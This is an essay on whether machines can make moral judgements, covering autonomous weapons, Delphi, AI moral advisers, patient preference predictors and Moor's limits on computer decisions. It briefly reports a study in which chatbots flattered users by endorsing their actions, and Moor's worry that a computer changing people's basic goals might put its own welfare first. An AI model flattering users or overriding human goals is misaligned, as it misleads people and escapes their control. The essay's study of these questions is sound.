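Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used this debate to argue against weapons that choose their own targets. Their argument has three steps:

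1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a list of principles.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. So a machine can't exercise moral judgement.

They wanted an objection that would apply to every future machine, unlike complaints about poor sensors, which engineers can fix. They mostly focused on the second step, but the first is weaker. Danaher pointed out that a programmer can give a machine rules for learning from examples and let it work out the moral part itself. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* uses chess to show how this could work. A program that learns to play well becomes sensitive to its king's safety without storing any statement about it. The essay also describes Noah Goodall's proposal for driverless cars, in which people would score recordings and simulations of crashes as morally better or worse, and a network would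 learn from the scores.

A trained network is a long list of numbers that a computer applies mechanically, so in one sense it does codify what it has learned. But McDowell and Dancy denied that people could state morality as principles, and nobody could state or follow a principle made of billions of numbers. A critic could make the stronger claim that no mechanical process can produce moral judgement, but would then have to explain how brains produce it. Purves and colleagues mention consciousness as one possible requirement for moral judgement, and they believe most philosophers of mind doubt a robot could have it.

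A system that learns moral judgement from cases does best on cases like the ones it learned from. If the moral meaning of ordinary facts can change without warning, the system will misjudge strange cases that nobody thought to include. Written rules have the same problem, and so do people, although a person may notice that a case is strange and ask someone else.

*A case for "killer robots"* distinguishes the claim that nobody could ever write the rules from the weaker claim that they would be too complicated to be practical. It also describes a way to avoid both problems, from a 2018 paper by Burri. A weapon doesn't need sophisticated moral judgement if people have done the moral reasoning beforehand and let it operate only within narrow limits. For example, a navy might let a gun fire by itself at missiles heading for a ship, where it is very unlikely to encounter a civilian.

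### Acting for the right reasons

Danaher uses invented figures to show why someone might choose the machine anyway. In the example, a human soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and misreads what he sees, so he picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. A machine with no grasp of morality picks the wrong one 5 per cent of the time. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out decisions, but reply that in war it also matters why someone acts.

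Purves and colleagues compare the machine with two soldiers. One is a racist who wants to kill people of a certain group but attacks only legitimate targets. The other is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would object to an army that chose to send either, even if neither broke the laws of war. They think a similar objection applies to the machine, though they allow that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

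The racist is a poor comparison because a machine doesn't hate anyone, and we worry about him partly because of what his hatred may lead him to do later. The sociopath is a closer comparison, but it is hard to see why a civilian should prefer the soldier who is four times as likely to shoot the wrong person.

The same question comes up in the mortgage office, with less at stake. The manager gives the electrician six months' grace since he doesn't want her to lose her home because of a broken wrist. A program gives her the same six months, in the same letter, because injured electricians usually recover and pay. In Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI*, the philosopher Martin Peterson accepts that AI can reach the decisions people would reach, but adds that "the causal history of those decisions differs in important ways".

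That difference could matter a great deal to the next borrower, whose injury is permanent. The manager still has a reason to show him mercy, even if the manager finally decides against it, but the program no longer has a basis for leniency because he probably won't pay. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2023) draws a related contrast between following a moral rule and following a proxy for it. He thinks chess suits machine learning because its rules and goal are completely definite, whereas nobody can fully specify in advance what would make, say, the outcome of a dispute just.

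Jen Semler, a philosopher at Cornell Tech, thinks a machine could in principle do something because it is right. In *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (2026), she told the podcaster Ben Byford that such a machine would have to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, choose an action and have some understanding of its obligations. She doesn't think it would have to be conscious. In her view, a being that worked exactly as we do but felt nothing would still be a moral agent. She also said that the only sure way she knows to make a moral agent is to raise a child, and that no existing AI system comes close to being one.

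In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) argues instead that a computer can't grasp moral reasons without feelings, because we know torture is wrong partly from having felt pain. Most people may learn it that way, but someone without children can understand why it is terrible to take a child from its parents. So people can grasp some wrongs they couldn't have suffered themselves.

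### Two programs that compare cases

Bruce McLaren avoided most of these difficulties by building programs that give no verdicts. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (McLaren, 2006) explains that ethics is hard to program because its principles are too abstract to apply by formal deduction, philosophers don't agree on which theory is best, and turning any theory into a program means simplifying it. His two programs used case-based reasoning, the method Kolodner had proposed for decision aids.

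The first, Truth-Teller, compared pairs of cases in which someone has to decide whether to tell the truth. In one pair, a young lawyer and an experienced lawyer must each decide whether to tell a client that she has never done this kind of work before. The young lawyer's client has a complicated tax problem, while the experienced lawyer's client wants a simple contract. Truth-Teller listed the reasons that applied to both cases, the reasons that applied to only one, and the reasons that were stronger in one than in the other. For example, both lawyers might lose a client by telling the truth, but the young lawyer has a stronger reason to tell it because she is more likely to make a costly mistake.

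The second program, SIROCCO, covered engineering ethics. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, publishes its opinions on difficult cases. Suppose an engineer is inspecting an apartment building for its owner, who tells him in confidence that the wiring is unsafe. A user would describe this to SIROCCO as a sequence of events, using a limited vocabulary. The program would look for past cases with a similar sequence, such as other conflicts between confidentiality and public safety, and for the parts of the society's code that might apply. It left the user to decide whether the engineer should report the owner.

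McLaren designed both programs to support people in ethical reasoning, although he called replacing people an even more significant goal. He thought that people were obliged to reach ethical conclusions themselves, and that a program that proposed decisions would oversimplify that obligation, even if its conclusions were correct. He also didn't want to build in an assumption about which form of ethical reasoning is best.

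His programs fit Dancy's view fairly well, since they let the same consideration carry different weight in different cases. But a person had to describe each case for them, so that person had already noticed which facts mattered. INTERNIST-1 had the same weakness.

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built a program that produces moral verdicts, but only for cases in which a patient refuses treatment that a doctor recommends. It used scores for how far each option respected the patient's autonomy, helped her and avoided harm, and it learned from a few cases on which ethicists agreed. It arrived at the rule that the doctor should challenge the refusal if the patient isn't deciding fully autonomously and would either suffer harm or lose a great deal of benefit. So a program can learn a moral rule that people can read and criticise, at least where someone has already reduced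 the options to three scores.

### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and visitors could type in almost any action and get a moral verdict. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training the language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made mostly by educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. Delphi judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong.

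The idea comes from Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that a philosopher could collect people's judgements of many cases and look for the pattern behind them. But Rawls wanted the considered judgements of competent people, thinking calmly about a case in which they had nothing to gain. Quick answers from online workers are much cheaper to collect, but they aren't considered judgements of this kind.

On situations it hadn't seen, Delphi matched the workers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4 matched them 79.5 per cent of the time without special training, and newer models may do better. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations that added context to a simple act. Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it moved by the same amount. This is good evidence that a machine can learn many exceptions without anyone writing them down.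 But, like MYCIN's evaluation, these tests measure only agreement with people.

Delphi also made mistakes that hardly anyone would make. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it rated $15 billion a wasteful amount to spend on Christmas presents for one's children, but $15 million okay. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What* reports that Delphi rated becoming a robot as bad but becoming a cyborg as acceptable. Visitors soon got racist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

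To measure Delphi's prejudices, Jiang and colleagues gave it about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them. Its errors were most common for poor and homeless people and people from places such as North Korea. When the statements used "should have the right" instead, the rejection rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Part of the problem was therefore that Delphi treated statements about what people are entitled to as statements about what they get. Delphi was also weak on other cultures, and classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

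Jiang and colleagues then put some rules back in. Their hybrid version breaks a situation into parts, gets Delphi's verdict on each part and on several rewordings, and adds verdicts from ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill". It then looks for the set of verdicts with the fewest contradictions. Delphi might approve of "achieving a greater good", for example, but when someone asks about genocide for the greater good, the verdicts against genocide outweigh that approval. Rawls had also come to think that principles and people's judgements of cases should sometimes correct each other, a process called *reflective equilibrium*.

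Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, had criticised an earlier account of Delphi and thought any model of this kind unsafe however accurate it became. Some of their complaints concern the data. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice rather than a moral judgement. Their main objection is to the task itself. A model like Delphi estimates

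p(j | s)

the probability that someone from the population it learned from would give judgement *j* about situation *s*. At best, it predicts the result of an opinion poll taken at a particular time. Talat and colleagues argue that people work out their ethics through debate and dissent, which an average can't replace. When only a minority thought women should vote, an accurate prediction of common opinion would have counted against them.

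Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of what certain people think, and say they don't necessarily endorse its training data. Talat and colleagues reply that a program that outputs "it's wrong" prescribes how to behave, whatever its makers intended. Different wording would partly meet this objection. "Seven in ten of the Americans we asked call this wrong" describes what people think, and an expressivist would say that a machine without attitudes could offer no more than that. But a manager who wants permission to evict the electrician can easily find it in a poll result.

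Delphi and most later tests of language models also start from a short scenario that someone has written to make the moral problem stand out. The electrician's file contains five missed payments and a letter from a hospital, but it doesn't mention that she keeps her tools in the garage and would have nowhere to work from if she lost the house.

### Whether people accept a machine's moral judgement

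Turing proposed his imitation game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. In 2008, the philosopher of technology Blay Whitby took a similar approach to moral judgement, asking when people would accept one from a machine. He argued that they would in some circumstances, and that this made the practical problems urgent, because systems were already advising on patient care and entitlement to benefits.

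He wasn't endorsing this. He warned that people think of computers as free of prejudice, but programs can express their designers' prejudices. If he is right, machines could replace people in moral judgement simply because people go along with them, long before philosophers agree on whether a machine can judge.

Later research supports part of his prediction. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice on 50 dilemmas from the language model GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. They found the advice convincing, but that doesn't show it was better, and they were reading about other people's problems.

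Simon Myers and Jim Everett found in the same year that people trusted a machine moral adviser less than a human one, even when both gave the same advice. People were especially wary of advice to sacrifice one person for the good of several. The two results may be compatible, since people can like advice and still dislike the idea that a machine produced it.

People can also follow advice without finding it convincing. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave people a moral dilemma and advice from ChatGPT, with or without a supporting argument. People followed the advice just as readily without the argument. The same was true when the researchers said the advice came from a human moral adviser, so the effect isn't specific to chatbots. Krügel and colleagues suspect that advice of any kind gives people an easy way out of a dilemma, and chatbots can give advice at any hour.

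This matters more because the advice can be inconsistent. In another 2025 study, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so a model could recommend opposite actions depending on how the question was phrased. The manager might be told "no" whether he asks "Should I evict her?" or "Should I let her stay?"

Chatbots may also tell users what they want to hear. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon reported in 2025 that language models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did. After discussing a real quarrel with a flattering model, participants were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering model's answers more highly, so asking users which adviser they prefer is a bad way to choose one.

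### Advisers that apply values and advisers that ask questions

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a machine adviser based on the *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts and is impartial and consistent. The adviser would aim for the same knowledge and consistency but take its moral standards from its user. The manager might tell it that he wants to treat borrowers alike and won't make anyone homeless to save the lender less than $20,000. It would gather the facts, compare the electrician with borrowers the manager dealt with earlier, and recommend a decision. It might show the manager that he gave more time to a salaried man with the same injury.

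This division of labour resembles Pathfinder's, in which the program did the calculating and Nathwani supplied the utilities. It also leaves the choice of basic values with a person, as Moor wanted. But if McDowell is right, the manager can't state all his values in advance, and applying his $20,000 limit will sooner or later lead to a result he finds appalling. The program could instead infer his values from his past decisions, as it would have to for a patient who can no longer speak, but then it would pick up his prejudices too. And if his values are bad, it will help him act on them more consistently.

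Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that people using such an adviser would do too little moral thinking themselves. They proposed a machine modelled on Socrates, which would question the user, supply facts, and point out vague terms and bad logic, but give no verdict. It might ask the manager what he means by treating borrowers alike, or where the electrician would work if she lost the garage.

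A machine like this wouldn't need to know the right answer, have attitudes, or contain a complete moral code, so the disputes over what a machine can judge matter much less here. It could still influence the manager through its choice of questions. If it asked three times about the lender's losses and never about the garage, he would probably notice the losses more. Lara and Deckers argued for the design but didn't test it, so we can't tell from their work whether such questions lead to better decisions.

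The experiment by Krügel and colleagues gives some reason for an AI to withhold its verdict, since people in a dilemma may accept an adviser's verdict without caring about the reasons. It also suggests that they won't enjoy having to decide for themselves. After twenty minutes of questions about the electrician, the manager can still ask another program whether to evict her.

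## Deciding as a particular person would have decided

Imitating one particular person looks like the right aim when doctors must choose treatment for a patient who can no longer choose for herself. Her quirks may be what they most need to know, whereas a lender copies its underwriter to get sound loans and has no use for his quirks.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Doctors revived her, but lack of oxygen had damaged her brain. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state, shows no sign of awareness, and is kept alive with artificial food and water. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted to be kept alive this way.

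When a patient cannot make a decision, the law or medical ethics in many countries requires others to use *substituted judgement*, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a question of fact (what the patient would choose now if she could) and a moral claim (that others should act on the answer).

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) sets out three standards, in order, for making decisions for a patient who can't make them herself. If she stated her wishes while she was able to, ideally in a written *advance directive*, her family and doctors follow those. If she didn't, they apply the second standard and use her values and past choices to work out what she would have wanted. If they know nothing about her values, they do what is best for her. Many people never write a directive, and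 between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when an important decision comes up.

### How well relatives predict

Nobody can ask S whether her husband has guessed right. To test such guesses, researchers describe imaginary situations to people who can still choose, ask what treatment they would want, and separately ask a relative to predict their answers. For example, researchers ask people to imagine that a stroke has left them in a coma for months, with recovery unlikely, and to say whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stops.

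Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and *surrogates*, the people who would decide for them. The surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly about 68 per cent of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that they were right 79 per cent of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, but only 58 per cent in scenarios involving dementia.

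Surrogates whom the patients had picked were no more accurate than next of kin appointed under the law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy either. People may assume that their relatives think as they do. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they had.

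Earp and colleagues describe surrogates' accuracy as close to chance. That seems too harsh if chance means the 50% accuracy of a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. But anyone who knows what most people want can beat a coin toss without knowing the patient.

### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues tested this with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise doesn't want it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both did better than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule used information about the patient's medical condition and none about her as an individual.

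Accuracy alone doesn't show who suffers from the errors. In one survey, 75 per cent of adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If 100 patients are in such a coma and 75 of them would want to stop treatment, a rule that always stops treatment gets 75 cases right but lets the other 25 die against their wishes. Surrogates who are right 68 per cent of the time in both groups get 68 cases right, but they keep 17 of those 25 alive. The choice between the rule and the surrogates depends on how much worse it is to let someone die who wanted to live than to keep someone alive who didn't.

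In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the *Patient Preference Predictor*. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would use the answers to estimate how likely a patient with given characteristics is to want a given treatment.

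This could identify some of the 25. For example, if members of a certain church usually want treatment to continue, the model would account for that. But it would still be wrong about people who disagree with most others like them. If it found that most young women of S's background would refuse tube feeding, her parents could reply that S was unlike most young women.

### Training a model on the patient's own words

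Earp and colleagues proposed the *Personalized Patient Preference Predictor* to meet this complaint. They would *fine-tune* a general language model (train it further) on text by or about the patient, which could include her emails, blog posts, social media activity and medical records. While she is well, she could also answer questions about imaginary treatments, or play games that make her trade one thing she values for another. After she loses the ability to decide, her relatives could add what they know. To combine the two kinds of predictor, designers could start from a model already trained on population surveys.

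The model would predict which treatment she would want and how she would want others to decide, including how much say her family should have. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how strongly she would feel. In S's case, it might predict from her own writing that she would want the feeding to continue, even though most women like her would not.

The proposal's backers acknowledged in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) that, as of April 2026, they had not finished and formally tested a version of it. They suggest comparing a version's predictions with healthy people's answers to imaginary cases, which is how researchers have tested relatives' predictions. Researchers could also study patients who are about to lose the ability to decide, predict their wishes from earlier records alone, and then ask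 them what they want. Some of these patients would recover and could answer again. But illness can change what people want, so a recovered patient's disagreement with the prediction wouldn't show that it was wrong at the time.

As with moral advice, a language model's answer could depend on the wording of the question. If S's husband asked whether she would want to "be let go", and her parents asked whether she would want to "be starved", the same model could give answers that support both sides.

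### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a working predictor of patients' treatment preferences uses survey data and machine learning, without a language model. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, one from facts likely to be in medical records, and one from richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

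That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65 per cent did, someone who always answered "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time. The study also covered only one treatment, and a doctor can infer little about a patient's wishes on feeding tubes from a yes-or-no answer about resuscitation.

Language models have had a larger test outside medicine. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys and experiments. A language model then predicted how each person had answered questions it hadn't seen answered, from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. These are the figures from the paper's latest version:

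| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| A model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people don't always agree with themselves. Researchers often allow for this by dividing one figure by the other:

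normalised accuracy = simulation's match with the person / person's match with their own earlier answers

The simulations built from interviews were 69.4 per cent accurate, and people repeating their own answers were 79.5 per cent accurate, which gives a normalised accuracy of about 87 per cent. An earlier version of the study reported a similar figure, and Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* described the simulations as 85 per cent as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Earp and colleagues then suggested that "something like 85% accuracy" in medicine would be much better than most surrogates. But the surrogates' 68 per cent isn't normalised, so the comparable figure for the interviews is 69.4 per cent, and even that comes from different questions, many with more than two possible answers.

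More information about a person improved predictions of their attitudes and personality, but not of their choices in economic games played for real money. This exception is worrying because a medical decision is also a choice with something at stake.

Later work gives similar results. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes simulations, built from more than 500 answers per person, that predicted further answers with 71.7 per cent accuracy but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers looked for. In tests on personality questionnaires, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models often stayed close to what is typical of people in general. Such a model can have a low average error and still miss what is distinctive about S, which a personal predictor is meant to capture.

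### A patient who was mistaken about the facts

Suppose a man of 80 has always told his family that he wants resuscitation because he believes it nearly always works. Many people share his mistake, according to *Most ED Patients Overestimate Success of CPR*. Only 10 to 20 per cent of patients given CPR survive to leave hospital, and about half of those have significant brain damage. A model trained on his words would correctly predict that he would choose resuscitation, but it would also copy his error.

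Earp and colleagues want a predictor to find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if he would have refused it out of panic or weakness of will. For example, they wouldn't withhold an intravenous drug just because the patient had a morbid fear of needles. For the man of 80, designers could divide the work as in Pathfinder, taking the chances of survival from medical research and only the values from him. The question would then be whether he would accept resuscitation for a 5 to 10 per cent chance of going home without serious brain damage, and he still might.

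This solution creates a problem for testing, because a predictor that corrects people's mistakes will lose points if researchers score it against what those people say they want. To avoid this, researchers would first have to give participants the true survival figures and check that they understood them.

Someone must also decide what counts as a mistake. A false belief about survival rates is an easy case, but suppose the man wants treatment because he believes God will heal him. His doctors may think that belief is just as false. If a program removed it before working out his wishes, it would be deciding as a different person would.

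### A patient whose wishes changed

Patients' wishes about the end of life can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients kept the same wishes, but about 30 per cent changed theirs unpredictably.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, imagines a woman, Alice, whose church taught that it is a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She repeated this for years in messages and posts. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept giving her family the old answer because she feared their judgement. She is then in a car crash. A model fine-tuned on all this text will probably predict that she wants life support, because she expressed the church's view far more often than her doubts. Giving recent messages more weight may not help, since her latest message might be an insincere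 one to her family.

Illness or injury can also change people in ways their earlier writing doesn't suggest. Suppose a climber wrote for years that she would rather die than be paralysed. A fall paralyses her, and after a hard year she tells a nurse that she is glad to be alive. Then pneumonia leaves her unconscious. That one remark should count for more than everything she wrote before the fall, but it would not reach a model trained on her emails unless the nurse wrote it down.

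If she had never woken after the fall, there would be no such remark, and substituted judgement would require her family to follow the wishes she last held, even if most people in her position come to think differently. People who have lived with paralysis for a year might be a better guide to what she would have come to want than her own emails. The impersonal predictor could therefore be more accurate than the personal one about her later wishes, but substituted judgement depends on the wishes she last held.

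### A correct prediction for reasons the patient would reject

Marchegiani imagines a model that correctly predicts a patient would refuse life support, but bases the prediction on her ordering Chinese takeaways and watching horror films. The example is meant to show that a model trained on personal data may still rely on patterns in the general population. If there are reliable patterns of this kind, the model wasn't right by luck. But the patient might be appalled to learn that her taste in films had helped decide whether she was kept alive.

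Earp and colleagues reply to critics who think a predictor must appreciate a patient's reasons by pointing out that we accept a relative's report of what a patient wanted even if the relative doesn't know why she wanted it. That is true, but the relative is repeating a choice the patient made. If her husband had instead inferred her wishes from her takeaway orders, we would respect his account less, however often his method was right. A better reply is that some patients wouldn't mind a prediction made without appreciating their reasons. People can say while they are still well which kinds of evidence others may use, and many might accept a statistical guess if the alternative was a worse guess by a relative.

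Marchegiani thinks the personal predictor fails whether or not the patient wrote something that bears on the decision. If she did, her family should read it, with its date and context. If she didn't, the model will fill the gap from its general training and sound just as confident. Marchegiani proposes a program that searches the patient's messages and quotes relevant passages for and against treatment. In Alice's case, the family would see both her years of religious posts and her recent doubts. They might also see things Alice wanted to hide from them, so someone needs to check the results in confidence first.

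The dilemma is a little too simple, because evidence can be spread over many remarks that mean little separately. S might never have mentioned feeding tubes, but she might have turned down risky treatment twice and often written that she hated depending on people. Somebody has to infer from this what she would have wanted, and her husband and parents may each see in it what they already believed. A model might do this better, or at least with less at stake. But the reasons it writes may have played no part in producing its answer, so the family would still need to see the original passages.

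### Whether a prediction can respect autonomy

A different objection would apply even to a perfect predictor. Autonomy means governing one's own life, and Annoni (2024) argues in *It is not about autonomy* that giving patients the "right" treatment isn't enough to respect it, because they have to make the decision themselves. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who described advance directives as "performative, not merely evidentiary". A woman who signs a directive refusing a ventilator has made a decision, just as signing a will gives away property. If she had only told a friend that she'd hate to be on one, that would be evidence of her wishes but not a decision.

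One reply is that a relative's guess isn't the patient's decision either. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two ideas of autonomy that clarify the dispute. The first is sovereignty, which means that patients consider the options and decide for themselves. Neither a program nor a relative can do that for them. The second is authenticity, which means that decisions fit the patient's own preferences. Either a program or a relative could serve that, and the more accurate one serves it better.

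This reply succeeds against anyone who rejects the program on grounds of autonomy but accepts the husband's guess. It doesn't show that a prediction has the authority of a choice. Annoni accepts that predictors might be worth having for other reasons, such as honouring a patient's identity or easing the burden on relatives. In their later work, Earp and colleagues agree that autonomy involves more than getting what one would have preferred.

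If S had signed a form appointing her husband, his decision might have an advantage unrelated to accuracy, because its authority would come from a choice she actually made. She could equally have appointed a program. People could also have a predictor draft an advance directive while they are well, then correct and sign it, which would make the prediction their own decision. But getting people to complete directives has been difficult for decades, and a review cited by Earp and colleagues found no evidence that planning ahead influences decisions at the end of life.

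### Advising the family or deciding for it

Rid and Wendler suggested three roles for their predictor. Doctors and relatives could discuss its prediction, follow it unless a relative objects, or follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. The second option resembles the step from level 5 to level 6 in the mortgage office, where a decision goes through if the underwriter doesn't object. Doctors could then follow a prediction that no relative has agreed to, for example because a daughter is too upset to object.

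Relatives might improve on the machine's prediction. If it is right 70 per cent of the time and S's husband 68 per cent, he can beat it by choosing the correct answer in only a little over half of the cases where they disagree. He may also have information the program lacks, such as what S said when her grandmother was dying. But he may find it hard to use that knowledge once he has read that there is a 90 per cent chance she would refuse treatment. The pressure would be worse if the model wrote in her style, and Marchegiani imagines a family reading "please just let me go" in a voice they recognise.

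He could write down his own view and his reasons before he sees the prediction. If his view differs from the prediction, the doctors can ask whether he is describing what S wanted or what he himself can bear, and they should examine the program's evidence just as closely. Some relatives would be relieved not to feel solely responsible. Others would feel they had to defend their memory of someone against a numerical prediction. Earp and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and want the tool to begin as optional support.

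Letting the predictor decide would spare relatives the decision and prevent them from putting their own interests first. Patients may object to this less than their families do. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) report in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* that surrogates liked the idea of a predictor but wanted control over its use.

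The predictors tested so far are near 70 per cent accurate, which is too close to relatives' accuracy to justify overruling relatives for accuracy alone. The case for relying on a predictor is stronger when a patient has no relatives or friends to ask. Several studies found that doctors predict patients' wishes even less accurately than surrogates do, so a predictor might improve on the doctor's guess. The doctor could still treat the prediction as advice and check whether the patient had ever told a nurse something different.

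## Decisions that should stay human even if machines make them better

Programs that predict an unconscious patient's wishes are so far only about as accurate as her relatives, so the relatives have good grounds for keeping the decision. If the programs became much more accurate, the relatives would need a different reason to keep it. The same goes for judges, managers and anyone else who keeps a decision because no machine makes it better.

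### Weizenbaum on judges and psychiatrists

Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that no human being should accept the bases of a computer's legal or psychiatric decisions, even when the decisions are correct. He called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we can't tell a computer. The University of St Andrews lecture slide *What computers shouldn't do* adds battlefield planning to his list and gives one of his reasons, that large AI programs are incomprehensible. For example, someone may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move against world champion Garry Kasparov.

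Moor replied that a computer with the right information could be competent. He also pointed out that a computer's "bases" could mean either its internal workings or the justifications it gives, and that Weizenbaum hadn't shown that either must be unacceptable. A computer might support a criminal sentence with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Moor didn't predict this, but he denied that anyone could rule it out in advance.

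This is a good reply to the claim that machines must judge badly, but Weizenbaum had already allowed that they might judge correctly. He needed to show that something is wrong with a correct decision when a machine makes it. Pointing out that programs are incomprehensible isn't enough, because engineers might make them easier to understand, and nobody can see inside a judge's head either.

Alrawashdeh thinks the problem is the nature of a computer's decisions, not their quality. Someone harmed by a moral agent can say that the agent wronged her. Suppose a cashier steals $4,000, and a judge lengthens her prison sentence to two years because he despises people like her. He has wronged her. If a program gives her the same sentence because of an error in its data, she loses just as much, but the program hasn't wronged her unless it is a moral agent. The officials who installed it may have wronged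 her. The difference is real, but it doesn't clearly favour the judge, because she might prefer a program that gets the sentence right to a person who can wrong her.

### Three rules that Moor rejected

Moor considered three general rules for limiting competent computers and found a counterexample to each.

The first rule is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. It has some appeal, because a computer could competently decide which shoe a man should put on first, but the intrusion would make his life worse. But if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives than people's did, Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, whatever people wanted. That argument is strong against a doctor who wants to keep deciding, since her mistakes harm her patients, but weaker against a patient who wants to decide about her own treatment, because we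 usually let adults refuse even treatment that would save them.

The second rule is that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Moor's counterexamples are factory work and long space flights, which can be so boring or dangerous that sparing people is worth some loss of competence. A factory might let a camera inspect curtain hooks even if it misses a few more bad ones than a person would, but the same loss would be harder to justify for aircraft bolts.

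The third rule, that computers should never make decisions people can't override, seemed the most reasonable to Moor. He imagined computers driving cars with far fewer deaths than people did, and accidents soaring whenever people took over. Suppose passengers grab the wheel 1,000 times a year, preventing 20 crashes and causing 60. Removing the wheel then avoids 40 crashes overall, although some people will be hurt in the 20 crashes that a passenger could have prevented. People could accept this and still keep a different kind of control, the power to take the cars off the road.

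Moor concluded that each rule reflects an important concern but doesn't work as a general rule. He wanted people to ask in each situation whether a computer's decisions would serve their goals and values better than a person's would.

### Basic goals, and Johnson's objection

Moor still thought computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or which should take priority. His examples include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. We use these goals to judge how well a computer is doing, and by definition we have no further goals for judging them. A computer that changed them might put its own welfare ahead of ours and then perform very well by the new standard.

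The same argument seems to apply to people. If we have no further standard for judging our basic goals, nobody can show that a person is competent to change them either. Moor left the choice to people because we want computers to work for our ends. Although he otherwise judged computers by results, this reason depends on the goals being ours, so better machines wouldn't weaken it.

A machine that could make moral judgements might not simply accept the goals people gave it. AI Impacts points out that we can ask whether anything we want or intend would be good, and that a machine able to ask this would have a kind of freedom. The machine could still respect Moor's limit by telling people that it thinks a goal is bad and letting them decide whether to change it.

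Moor thought his limit left computers plenty to do, since people rarely change their basic goals. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that people can't keep the choice of values away from computers this way, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make.

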